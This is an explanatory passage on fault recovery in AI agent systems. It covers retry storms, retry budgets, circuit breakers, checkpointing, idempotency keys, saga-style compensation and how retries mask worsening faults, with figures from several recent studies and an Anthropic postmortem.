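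Retries add the most load when the service is already failing. If calls fail independently and the limit is 27 attempts, the average number of calls per exchange rate is 1.1 when a tenth of calls fail, 2 when half fail and 9.4 when nine-tenths fail. Retries add little load to a healthy service, so the danger is easy to overlook in testing.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a case with only one layer. A server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the normal traffic, so the server then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, and a second after that it rejects 300. The overload starts at 1% and keeps growing, and first attempts make up less and less of the server's completed work. If the server crashes, its traffic moves to the other servers and overloads them too. Cutting the incoming traffic to 9,000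 requests a second may not end the overload, since rejecting requests also takes work.

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a general account of failures in which a temporary disturbance tips a system into an overload that continues after the disturbance has gone. Something inside the system sustains the overload, very often retries.

A simplified example shows how retries can keep a service overloaded after a fault has cleared. A rate service can handle 1,000 calls a second, and agents normally need 600 rates a second, with up to three attempts for each. A network fault cuts off the service for a minute. Every call fails, so the agents make three calls for each rate, or 1,800 a second. When the network recovers, these calls exceed the service's capacity, and its queue grows until most answers arrive after the callers have given up and called again. The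 service is running at full capacity but returning almost no answers in time to be used. It handled demand for 600 rates a second before the fault, but it can now recover only if demand falls below 333, when three attempts for each rate would fit within its capacity. With 27 attempts instead of three, demand would have to fall to 37.

Backoff alone doesn't solve this, because it only delays each retry. If new requests keep arriving at the same rate, the service eventually receives as many calls per second as it would without backoff.

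In Bronson and colleagues' terms, the example service is "stable" at 300 requests a second and "vulnerable" at 600. Operators often run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is more efficient. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

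Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found that metastable failures, which persist after their trigger is gone, are uncommon but severe. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they collected, including an AWS outage in December 2021 that lasted over nine hours and disrupted airlines and payment systems. The longest incident, at IBM, lasted more than three days. In over half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by dropping requests. The study covered conventional cloud services, so it gives no rate for agent systems. But agents call the same kind of services, and a model that retries a tool on its own adds a layer of retries that may not appear in any configuration file.

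It is still difficult to predict which systems are vulnerable to metastable failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services so that an engineer can estimate the conditions under which a service would fail this way.

### Limits on retries

The simplest protection is to retry in only one layer. Google also recommends limiting the retries per request and giving each server process a retry budget, such as 60 a minute, after which it fails requests instead of retrying them. But the total number of retries allowed grows with the number of processes, so 500 agents, each running in its own process, could still make 500 retries a second between them.

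A retry budget set as a share of traffic avoids that problem. Slides published by the computing association USENIX (2018) give the example of capping retries at 10% of outgoing requests. In the rate-service example, agents that need 600 rates a second could then send at most 667 calls a second. The service can handle 1,000, so it would recover once the network did.

A circuit breaker goes further and stops all calls to a tool when the tool's errors pass a threshold. After a pause, it lets a trial call through and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. Suppose 200 invoices need a rate from a provider that has gone down. With three attempts of 30 seconds each, the payment agent would spend five hours waiting for timeouts. A breaker that opens after five failed calls reduces this to two and a half minutes plus the occasional trial call, and the agent can use the second provider for the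 remaining invoices.

The Amazon Builders' Library is less favourable to circuit breakers because they give a system a second mode of behaviour, which is hard to test, and can add considerable time to recovery. Amazon prefers a token bucket, in which each retry uses up a token. While tokens remain, every failed call may retry, and when they run out, retries continue only at a fixed slow rate. These drawbacks of circuit breakers probably matter less for an agent with a good substitute tool, because the breaker redirects the work to that tool, but someone has to check that the substitute can handle the sudden extra traffic.

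### Repairs that change the request

Persistent faults need a repair that changes something. Argument repair corrects the call. If the rate tool requires a date as 2026-10-07 and the agent sends 7/10/26, the tool will reject the call every time, but its error message usually names the faulty field, so the model can rewrite it.

Tool substitution sends the request to a different tool. This works when a provider has gone down, as long as the substitute is equivalent. Two exchange-rate services may both return a number called "rate" even though one includes a fee. Suresh Babu and Agrawal add that a substitute's permissions and side effects must be compatible, as well as its meaning.

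In refreshed retrieval, the agent replaces outdated or incomplete information by searching again with a different query, bypassing a stored copy, or going to another source. Replanning is the broadest of these repairs. The agent drops its planned steps and finds another way to reach the goal, for example by paying the supplier from a dollar account so that it needs no exchange rate. This can work around a fault that no local repair would fix, but a full replan discards good work along with bad and may repeat actions that have already taken effect.

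Suresh Babu and Agrawal match repairs to faults in a fixed table, which in simplified form runs as follows:

| Fault | Repair | When to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or unavailable tool | Retry after a wait, use an equivalent tool, or plan around it | Timeouts continue and there is no substitute |
| Rejected arguments | Correct the arguments | The tool rejects the corrected call |
| Malformed or partial output | Request a corrected output or use another tool | The new output is also invalid |
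| Wrong choice of tool | Replan the step with fewer tools to choose from | The agent keeps choosing badly |
| Old or insufficient information | Search again or use another source | The evidence is still old or thin |
| Conflicting sources | Check an independent source | The conflict outlasts the budget |
| Unsupported answer | Find evidence and rewrite the answer from it | The verifier still rejects it |
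| Loop without progress | Stop, then replan from a sound earlier state | The budget runs out |

The right-hand column is as important as the middle one, because without it the system would keep applying the wrong repair indefinitely after a wrong diagnosis.

### An orchestrator that chooses among repairs

Suresh Babu and Agrawal's self-healing orchestrator implements this table in code. It first tries local repairs that use few resources, and reserves replanning and escalation for faults those repairs can't fix. Its recovery budget counts retries, replans, substitutions and model switches separately, and also limits time and cost. Both successful and failed repairs use up the budget.

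In the payment example, with a budget of two retries and one substitution, it might work like this:

| Signal | Inferred class | Action | Budget left | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply in 30 seconds | Timeout | Wait, then retry | One retry, one substitution | No result to check |
| No reply again | Timeout | Wait longer, then retry | One substitution | No result to check |
| Third timeout | Unavailable tool | Ask the second provider | None | 1.101 is within 1% of yesterday's 1.098, so the verifier accepts it |

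These rows are also the trace, since the orchestrator records the signal, the class it inferred, the repair, the verifier's verdict and the remaining budget each time it acts. If the verifier had rejected the last rate, the rejection would have become a new signal. With no budget left, the orchestrator could only have returned a partial result with a warning, if that was safe, or else escalated or stopped.

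To test the design, Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote 100 synthetic tasks, 20 in each of five categories such as multi-step workflows and resolving contradictions. The tools were simulated, with functions such as order lookup and shipping estimates, and the main experiment used no language model. A program injected seven kinds of fault into the tool steps: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed outputs, changed data formats, partial responses, stale information and contradictory evidence. Running each task with five methods, six fault rates and three random seeds gave 9,000 runs.

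| Method | Tasks completed | Completed at the two highest fault rates | Average calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | 1.61 |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 2.24 |
| Repeated reasoning and action | 94.1% | 85.7% | 3.63 |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 85.2% | 3.63 |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 97.3% | 3.25 |

Most of the improvement over no recovery came from retrying. At the four lower fault rates, retry alone completed 98.4% of tasks, while self-healing completed 99.6% and used one more call per task. Diagnosis helped more when faults were frequent.

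It was also more useful when attempts were scarce. In a separate experiment, Suresh Babu and Agrawal gave three of the methods the same number of recovery attempts:

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Full replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

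Self-healing with one attempt did about as well as retry alone with two, and with three attempts it matched retry alone with five. So choosing the right repair saved one or two attempts. That hardly matters for a quick lookup, but it could matter a great deal if each attempt takes ten minutes or acts on a customer's account.

When Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed the component that infers the class of fault, completion fell from 99.3% to 95.7% on runs with a nonzero fault rate. Removing the verifier changed nothing, because these faults all produced errors that the orchestrator could detect without it. Removing the trace didn't lower completion either, so a team that judged components by completion alone might drop the trace even though its operators need it.

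The benchmark probably overstates how well retries work. Retry alone rescued 73% of runs with stale information and 86% of runs with contradictory evidence, although a real out-of-date document stays out of date when the agent fetches it again. The likely reason is that the random seed used to generate faults depended on the number of the recovery attempt, so each retry drew again and often got a clean result. Many faults that would persist in practice were therefore transient in the test. Targeted repair could have a larger advantage in a real system, provided that the system infers the class of fault correctly. The benchmark gives little evidence on whether it would, since the same people wrote the fault templates and the rules for recognising them.

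### Why the verifier scored zero silent failures

Another 7,200 runs tested silent failures, in which the program replaced some correct tool outputs with well-formed, plausible but wrong ones and gave no error signal. Self-healing without a verifier returned a wrong answer in 17.6% of runs, retry alone in 14.6%, and self-healing with a verifier in none.

The difference between 17.6% and 14.6% does not show that self-healing without a verifier is worse than retrying. Neither method detected or repaired anything in this test, so in practice they did the same thing. Each method faced a different random draw of faults because its name was part of the random seed. With 1,200 runs per method, a three-point gap is about two standard errors, and one gap of that size among five unverified methods is not very surprising.

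The verifier did produce the zero, but it had an advantage that few live systems can offer. It checked results against each task's own success criteria, and the injected faults were designed to violate those criteria. The payment agent can't check its exchange rate this way, because if the company already knew the right rate it wouldn't need the tool. A check such as "within 1% of yesterday's rate" would reject 1.07 but accept 1.095 on a night when the true rate was 1.10. If a verifier caught only 55% of wrong answers, as the model judge in Dubey's experiments did, and every repair then worked, a silent failure rate of 15% would fall to about 7%. Suresh Babu and Agrawal warn against taking the result as a guarantee outside their synthetic tasks and fault templates.

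Suresh Babu and Agrawal also ran a small experiment in which a live model chose the tools, wrote the arguments and composed the answers, while the tools remained simulations. Retry alone, full replanning and self-healing each completed all 30 of their runs, so the comparison could not show which was best. Turning the verifier on in a further test raised completion from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30. They present these results as a sign that the loop works with a live model, and the results support no more than that.

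### Repairing only the affected part of a run

In a system of several agents, the step where a failure is detected is often not the one that needs repair. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel planner built from three agents. A family of five wants a week in three cities for at most $3,000. One agent picks the cities, another collects accommodation and transport options, and the last assembles the itinerary, combining $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport for a total of $3,600. Each price is correct and each agent has done its job, but the plan is $600 over budget.

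Retrying the last step won't help, because none of the lodging options that suit the family costs $2,280 or less. Starting again would repeat the choice of cities and the transport search, which were fine. Dittany, the repair system that Sun and colleagues built, keeps the route and the transport, sends an agent to look for more lodging and finds some for $1,980, which brings the total to $2,700.

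To do this, Dittany needs a record of what each step is for. Before the run, a language model breaks the user's request into required results and writes acceptance conditions for each one, such as "lodging for five" or "total at most $3,000". Dittany records which steps use which results in what Sun and colleagues call a contribution graph. During the run, it checks each action at four points: the choice of tool or agent, the inputs, the execution and the result. Programs check arithmetic and formats, while a language model judges matters such as whether a source supports a claim.

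How Dittany repairs a failed step depends on whether the step had the inputs it needed. If it did, Dittany repairs only that step by retrying it, correcting an argument, recomputing a figure or using another tool. If an input was missing or unsuitable, Dittany adds steps or revises the unfinished part of the plan. It keeps all earlier results that still meet their conditions and rechecks any that the new plan uses differently. It treats three assessments in a row without progress as a stall. When the budget or the possible repairs run out, Dittany is designed to report the unmet conditions rather than invent the missing values.

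Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 30 open-source applications, with 300 tasks for each. Dittany raised accuracy from 58.0% without repair to 84.8%. It used 18% more tokens in total but fewer per correct result, about 49,000 compared with 61,000 without repair. The best of four rival repair methods was Reflexion, which reached 63.5% by giving agents a written critique of a failed attempt and having them try again. Returning to an earlier saved state and rerunning the rest scored 58.2%, almost the same as no repair, and the other two methods did worse than no repair.

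The kinds of repair had very different effects when Sun and colleagues tested them separately:

| Version | Tasks correct | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | 318 million |
| Repair of single steps only | 52.5% | 326 million |
| Repair of the plan only | 69.2% | 451 million |
| Both | 84.8% | 375 million |

Repairing single steps without also repairing the plan made results worse, and Sun and colleagues do not explain why. The system may have kept correcting steps when the real problem was their inputs. Combined with plan repair, however, step repair raised accuracy by more than 15 points and reduced token use, presumably because many faults no longer needed a change of plan.

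Many of the gains came from meeting requirements that the original agents had missed. For example, a stock-analysis application often produced a report without the required volatility figure, even though it had already fetched the prices needed to calculate it. Of 279 such cases, Dittany completed 276, Reflexion four and the rollback method five. That result depends on having a check for the volatility figure. Developers can give Dittany checks and repair templates for their own field, so part of its lead may come from knowledge that the other systems didn't have.

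Dittany also failed on 431 tasks that the agents had completed without it, or 8.3% of their successes, while it rescued 75% of their failures. Chance may explain part of both figures, since agents can behave differently on a second run. If these rates are accurate, Dittany helps when more than about 10% of runs would otherwise fail, according to the condition that Vasudev and colleagues derived for when intervention helps. The results for individual applications roughly fit this. Accuracy rose in 24 of them and fell in four, and in three of those four the agents had already been right more than 96% of the time. In a financial-advice application, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 91.0%.

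Reflexion beat Dittany by nine points on applications built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, and one of the weaker methods overall beat it by eight points on those built with OpenAI's framework. All the experiments used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same model graded the answers that a program couldn't check, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the agents. Sun and colleagues had to estimate part of the token use.

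Even with both kinds of repair, 1,372 of the 9,000 final results were wrong. Dittany's checks missed about a fifth of the runs that contained a failure. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong results reached the user with a list of unmet conditions and how many looked complete.

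## Checkpoints, restarts and undoing actions

Retries, substitutes and new plans work only while the agent is still running. If it crashes or hangs, something outside it has to restart it, and the new process has to determine what the old one had already done.

### Restarting from a clean state

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, makes restarts part of a program's structure. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* explains that a supervisor process restarts worker processes to keep them running. The developer chooses whether to restart only the process that crashed, that process and those that started after it, or every process under the supervisor. According to Erlang's *OTP Design Principles*, the supervisor itself shuts down if more than a set number of restarts occur within a set time. With a limit of one restart in five seconds, a second crash within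 that time stops the supervisor, and the supervisor above it must then handle the problem.

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running services in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs), keeps restarting a failed container indefinitely under its default policy. The design proposal *KEP-5593* describes how it waits 10 seconds before the first restart, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes, so that a container that keeps crashing doesn't tie up the machine. The default policy applies whatever the reason for the exit, so Kubernetes would also restart an agent that someone had stopped by ending its process.

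A restart works when the fault lies in what a program has accumulated while running, such as leaked memory, a dead database connection or two threads waiting for each other. Clearing that state removes the fault without anyone having to diagnose it. An agent also accumulates context, which after 200 invoices may be full of old error messages and abandoned plans. Starting with a fresh context removes them. But a restart can't fix a fault that comes from outside the cleared state. If a malformed invoice at the head of the queue crashes the agent, the agent will crash again after every restart.

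Clearing the state also destroys evidence. Engineers can usually still read the previous container's logs, as the troubleshooting guide *CrashLoopBackOff* shows, but anything the agent kept only in memory is gone, including the steps that led to the crash. Unsaved work is lost too, so if the agent had paid 140 of 200 invoices, the new process has no record of which ones were paid.

A crash loop, in which a program repeatedly crashes and restarts, can look like a working service. Kubernetes groups containers into pods and reports a pod as "Running" once at least one of its main containers has started properly, but its *Pod Lifecycle* page warns that this status is only a simple summary. Suppose a memory leak crashes the payment agent every 36 minutes, or 40 times a day, and each restart takes 10 seconds. The agent is up 99.5% of the time, so almost anyone who checks will see "Running", although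 up to 40 tasks a day are interrupted. Rackspace's *CrashLoopBackOff in Kubernetes* describes a container that restarts 40 times in a day without triggering an alert on its crash-loop status, and recommends watching the restart count instead.

### Durable execution

To keep its work through a restart, an agent needs checkpoints, saved states from which interrupted work can resume. Durable execution builds them from a log:

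1. Before each step, the system records on disk that the step is starting, with its inputs.
2. It carries out the step, which may be a model call or a tool call.
3. It records the result.
4. After a crash, a new process runs the workflow from the top. Wherever the log holds a result, the process uses that result and skips the step.
5. At the first step without a result, it starts doing real work again.

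An agent that crashed on invoice 141 would go through the first 140 again in moments, without contacting the bank, and end up with the same notes as before.

The log must include the model's outputs as well as the tools' results. If the new process called the model again, it might get a different plan that no longer matched the recorded results. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding differences in graphics processors can change the model's text from one run to the next, even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes output least random. Tool results can vary too. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, treats restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps after it as separate operations, because a command that depends on the network may give a different result the second time.

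Zheng and colleagues tested what happens when an agent goes back to a checkpoint and its model has to write a request again. The agent transferred 500 dollars to a payee through a simulated bank, which recognised duplicates by a reference number that the model had made up. After the transfer, the agent crashed and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. The model then made up a new reference, so the bank accepted a second transfer. This happened in all 10 trials, whereas 10 trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The test used only one model, Qwen3-32B, but any agent whose model writes the reference has the same weakness.

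### A refund paid twice

Even a complete log has a gap if the agent crashes between taking an action and recording its result. For example, a payment service might pay a customer's 80-euro refund just before the shop's agent crashes, so the log doesn't show that the refund was paid.

| Moment of the crash | Log entry | Has the customer been paid? | Total after resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Started | No | €80 |
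| After the payment, before the result is in the log | Started | Yes | €160 |
| After the result is in the log | Completed | Yes | €80 |

The first two rows have the same log entry, so the resumed run cannot tell them apart. Recording the refund as completed before making the call replaces this error with another, because the customer gets no refund if the agent crashes in between. The log and the payment service are separate systems, and the agent can't update both in a single operation.

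An idempotency key solves the problem if the payment service supports it. The agent sends a unique key with its request, and the service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. This makes the payment idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect whether the agent requests it once or several times. The total is then 80 euros in all three rows.

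This depends on the second request having the same key. Ordinary code should therefore create the key and save it before the first call, or derive it from something fixed, such as the refund case number. An order number might be a bad choice because it would block a second, legitimate refund on the same order.

If the payment service doesn't support keys, the resumed run can search the order's payment history before paying. If it finds an 80-euro refund, it records the result and moves on. This is less reliable than using a key, since a recent payment may take time to appear and some services offer no search. If the system still can't tell whether the refund was paid, it must either pay again and risk a double refund, or hold the payment and risk leaving the customer unrefunded. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reuses the results of completed actions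 but doesn't automatically repeat an action whose outcome is uncertain. Holding the refund seems the better choice, because a person can check the account and resolve the case in a minute.

Agent frameworks do not always recover correctly from a crash, though developers may assume they do. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five widely used frameworks with simple programs in place of language models, and used a separate ledger to count how often each action took place. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated completed tasks after a crash, even when it had already saved their results, but not after a pause for human input. pydantic-graph 1.x could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it left the work unfinished but did not duplicate any actions.

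According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes "without re-running completed work", but version 1.15.2 ran a completed step again. A counter in the program's saved state ended at 11, as if the step had run once, because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its starting values. Only Khan's ledger showed the second execution. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice and the saved state would still have looked correct.

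Khan also had several processes resume the same LangGraph approval at once. In most configurations, every process carried out the approved action. The results apply to particular versions, and others cannot easily check them because Khan, an independent researcher, has not yet released the test code.

### When the checkpoint contains the fault

A checkpoint preserves whatever was in the agent's context, including mistakes. Suppose the payment agent writes the invented rate of 1.07 into its notes at 2:00, saves a checkpoint at 2:05 and crashes at 2:10. Restoring the 2:05 checkpoint brings back the wrong rate every time, so restarting from it can't clear the error.

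Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, therefore separate the newest checkpoint from the newest one that is fit to use:

$$s = \max B, \qquad \ell = \max\{\,b \in B : b \text{ is supported}\,\}$$

$B$ is the set of saved checkpoints, ordered by age. A checkpoint is "supported" if the current evidence and rules allow the agent to continue from it. In the example, $s$ is the 2:05 checkpoint and $\ell$ might be one from 1:55. A checkpoint can lose support, for instance when an approval expires.

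An agent may have no safe way to continue even from a sound checkpoint. If it made three payments between 1:55 and the crash, going back to 1:55 removes both the wrong rate and the agent's record of those payments. Zhang and Liu therefore require a decision about what to do next as well as where to restart, and stopping must be one of the options.

Twenty-four small tests with files showed that a system can restore a rejected version perfectly, repair it later and still finish the task. In that case, neither a check of the restored data nor the final result reveals that the system restarted from the wrong version. However, the tests supplied the rules for judging each version. They don't address how the payment agent would discover that 1.07 is wrong, which is the harder part.

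### Sagas and compensation

Going back to 1:55 restores the agent's notes but leaves the money where it is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues more generally that a system can always roll back an agent's context, by cutting off the later part, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world.

Database researchers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, and a long one can keep other users waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of shorter transactions, each with a compensating transaction that amends its effects. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

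$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\; C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Here $T_i$ is a step and $C_i$ is its compensation. If an agent books a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Compensating differs from undoing because other people can see and act on each step as soon as it finishes. If the payment agent sends 5,000 euros to the wrong supplier and the supplier returns it a week later, the balance is right again, but the company has gone a week without the money and may have paid bank fees. The supplier could also have refused to return it. The agent cannot unsend a message, but it can send a correction, which leaves the recipient with two messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate apps on a screen, has a rollback window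 that marks the effects it cannot compensate, so that users don't assume "undo" reverses everything.

Even an exact restoration can do damage. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent edited a file, and then someone else edited it too. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

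Some actions are reversible only if the agent prepares for it. For example, a deleted database can't be restored unless its contents were saved first. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, every tool that changes something therefore has three parts: one saves what a reversal would need, one makes the change, and one can restore the earlier state. STRATUS, a group of agents that repairs running computer services, also has an undo mechanism.

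### Four classes of action

These differences determine what a repair may do after a failure:

| Class | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up an exchange rate | Repeat it freely |
| Reversible | Editing a private draft | Restore the saved copy, if nobody has changed or used the new one |
| Compensable | Booking a refundable hotel room | Cancel, and accept the fee |
| Irreversible | Sending an email to a customer | None, so hold the action back until everything else has succeeded |

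The same tool can belong to different classes at different times. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state is fully recorded, there is authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a change to a private draft is no longer exactly reversible once a customer has read it.

The two researchers also used five classes to sort 536 tools from 20 servers that agents can connect to. They labelled 62% of the tools read-only and 21.5% irreversible. The irreversible tools made up 57% of the 203 that change something. The researchers produced these draft labels with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, the new rating matched the draft for only 75. Of the other 73, 67 moved to a less reversible class, so the draft may well overstate how reversible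 the tools are.

### Transaction systems for agents

*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to groups of planning agents, with compensation for single operations and for whole workflows. Several later systems delay actions to avoid needing compensation. *Cordon* (2026), for example, holds back a task's external effects until it has checked them together.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in the most detail. The system sits between the agent and its tools. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the flight and hotel reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent only that it is queued. Once the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of effects, checks that no earlier work on the same bookings is unfinished, and sends the email. If a step has failed, it cancels the reservations in reverse order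 and discards the email. The drawback is that the agent can't use the reply to an irreversible action in its next step, because the action hasn't happened yet.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with faults injected into 30% of tool calls. They counted a task as a clean success only if it produced no duplicates or leftover effects. Atomix had 17 clean successes in 30 tasks, and restoring a checkpoint and replaying had 16. The other six methods, including sagas, had at most two. The fault rate was far higher than most real systems would see, and with only 30 tasks, Atomix's true clean success rate could be from 37% to 75%.

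The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay appeared in a test with real outgoing messages. In 500 trials, the workflow failed in some way and the message should never have left:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

In a companion test, every method delivered the 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix did not score zero by blocking everything. Two older techniques also scored zero, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on someone classifying each tool correctly. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If an email goes out and a bank transfer then fails, it can only report what happened.

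*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) also uses compensation but takes most of the work away from the model. RAC records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, ordinary code goes through the log backwards and runs the compensating action for each completed call, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". RAC then adds a summary of what was undone to the agent's context. Developers can list the pairs of actions in advance, or RAC can use a model to find them.

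On customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 45% to 90% for a plain LangGraph agent. These figures count a run as a success if the agent declined the task and left nothing behind. The methods differed more when failures came without any warning in the task description. Perera and colleagues ran three such tests three times each, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

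| Test | Plain LangGraph | LangGraph with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine stops temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine stops for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs per test are too few to rank the methods with confidence. Perera and colleagues also had to rewrite parts of SagaLLM to get it to run, so the original might have done better. The flight test requires cancelling two bookings after a third fails, which is the kind of problem sagas are designed to handle, but all four methods failed it in all three runs with a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

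Compensation can also be excessive. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the test with the permanently stopped machine, it replanned ten times and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a live system, each compensation could send someone a cancellation.

RAC and the classification by Waghmare and Sufi treat unfamiliar tools in opposite ways. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unclassified tool as irreversible unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class. RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if no compensating action can be found for it. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification and argue that no compensation system could reverse such a tool anyway. But a system can still report that it could not reverse an action. If RAC found no compensating action for the tool that sends confirmations, it would cancel the flight and the hotel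 and report a complete rollback, while the customer still had an email confirming the trip.

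## How successful recovery conceals a growing fault

A recovery masks a fault when it keeps the fault out of the results or figures that people watch. Every successful repair does this to some extent, because its purpose is to let the task finish despite the fault. Masking becomes a problem when the fault is getting worse. Operators then miss the early stages, when the fault would be easiest to fix, and learn of it only when the recovery no longer works.

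### Retries flatten the trend

Suppose the payment agent may call the rate tool up to three times, and each attempt fails with probability $f$, independently of the others. The agent ends up without a rate only if all three attempts fail, so

$$\text{visible failures} = f^3, \qquad \text{average attempts} = 1 + f + f^2$$

| Calls that fail | Visible failures | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0008% | 1.02 |
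| 5% | 0.0125% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| 40% | 6.4% | 1.56 |

When call failures rise from 2% to 20%, the agent still gets a rate more than 99% of the time. With 200 foreign invoices a night, it would miss a rate about once in 625 nights when 2% of calls fail, and once every five nights when 10% fail. An operator could easily put a miss every five nights down to chance.

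Because visible failures grow with the cube of $f$, they stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. Raising $f$ from 20% to 40% adds seven times as many visible failures as raising it from 2% to 20%. Suppose the call failure rate starts at 2% and grows by two percentage points a week, and an alarm goes off when 5% of lookups fail visibly. The alarm would go off after two weeks without retries, but after 18 weeks with them, when 38% of calls would be failing.

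The retries still show up in the number of attempts and the running time, but someone has to be looking at these to notice. As the failure rate rises from 2% to 20%, average attempts go up by about a fifth, and if each failed call takes 30 seconds to time out, the nightly run takes about 23 minutes longer.

All this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the provider is down completely for a fifth of the night, three calls within a minute will usually all fail, and the dashboard will show a failure rate of nearly 20%. Retries mask scattered faults best, for example when one of five servers behind the provider's address is broken and each call goes to a server at random.

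### Wrong answers that retries let through

A retry happens only after something has detected an error. Suppose an attempt is right 80% of the time, visibly wrong 15% of the time and silently wrong 5% of the time, and the system retries visible errors until it has made three attempts. It makes an average of $1 + 0.15 + 0.15^2 = 1.1725$ attempts, so

$$\text{right} = 0.80 \times 1.1725 = 93.8\%, \qquad \text{silently wrong} = 0.05 \times 1.1725 = 5.9\%$$

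and the remaining $0.15^3$, or 0.3%, still fail visibly. For 1,000 payments, this gives:

| Result | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 938 |
| Visible failure | 150 | 3 |
| Silent failure | 50 | 59 |

The nine extra silent failures are payments that failed visibly at first and then went wrong unnoticed on a retry. Retrying also produces 138 more correct payments, or 16 for each extra silent failure, so it is still worthwhile unless the harm from a silent error is more than 16 times the benefit of turning a visible failure into a correct payment.

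Retries cut the error rate on the dashboard from 15% to 0.3%, but the payments themselves improve far less. The silent failure rate, which Suresh Babu and Agrawal define as a share of completed outputs, is 5.9% with or without retries. The share of wrong or missing payments that are silent rises from one in four to 19 in 20, so an operator who investigates every visible failure now examines only a small part of what goes wrong.

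If the tool gets worse in a way that no check detects, the dashboard doesn't change. If silent errors double from 5% to 10% of attempts while visible errors stay at 15%, visible failures remain at 0.3% but silent failures reach 11.7%. The proportions also shift if the model invents a rate after a failed lookup, because that turns a visible error into a silent one.

### How three bugs at Anthropic escaped its tests

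A model's ability to correct itself can hide a fault in the infrastructure that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded the answers of its language model, Claude, in August and September 2025.

| Bug | Start | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 4 September |
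| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software that picks the next word sometimes dropped the likeliest one | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked that day, but engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, two days later, the error affected 16% of requests. The first fix came 30 days after the error appeared.

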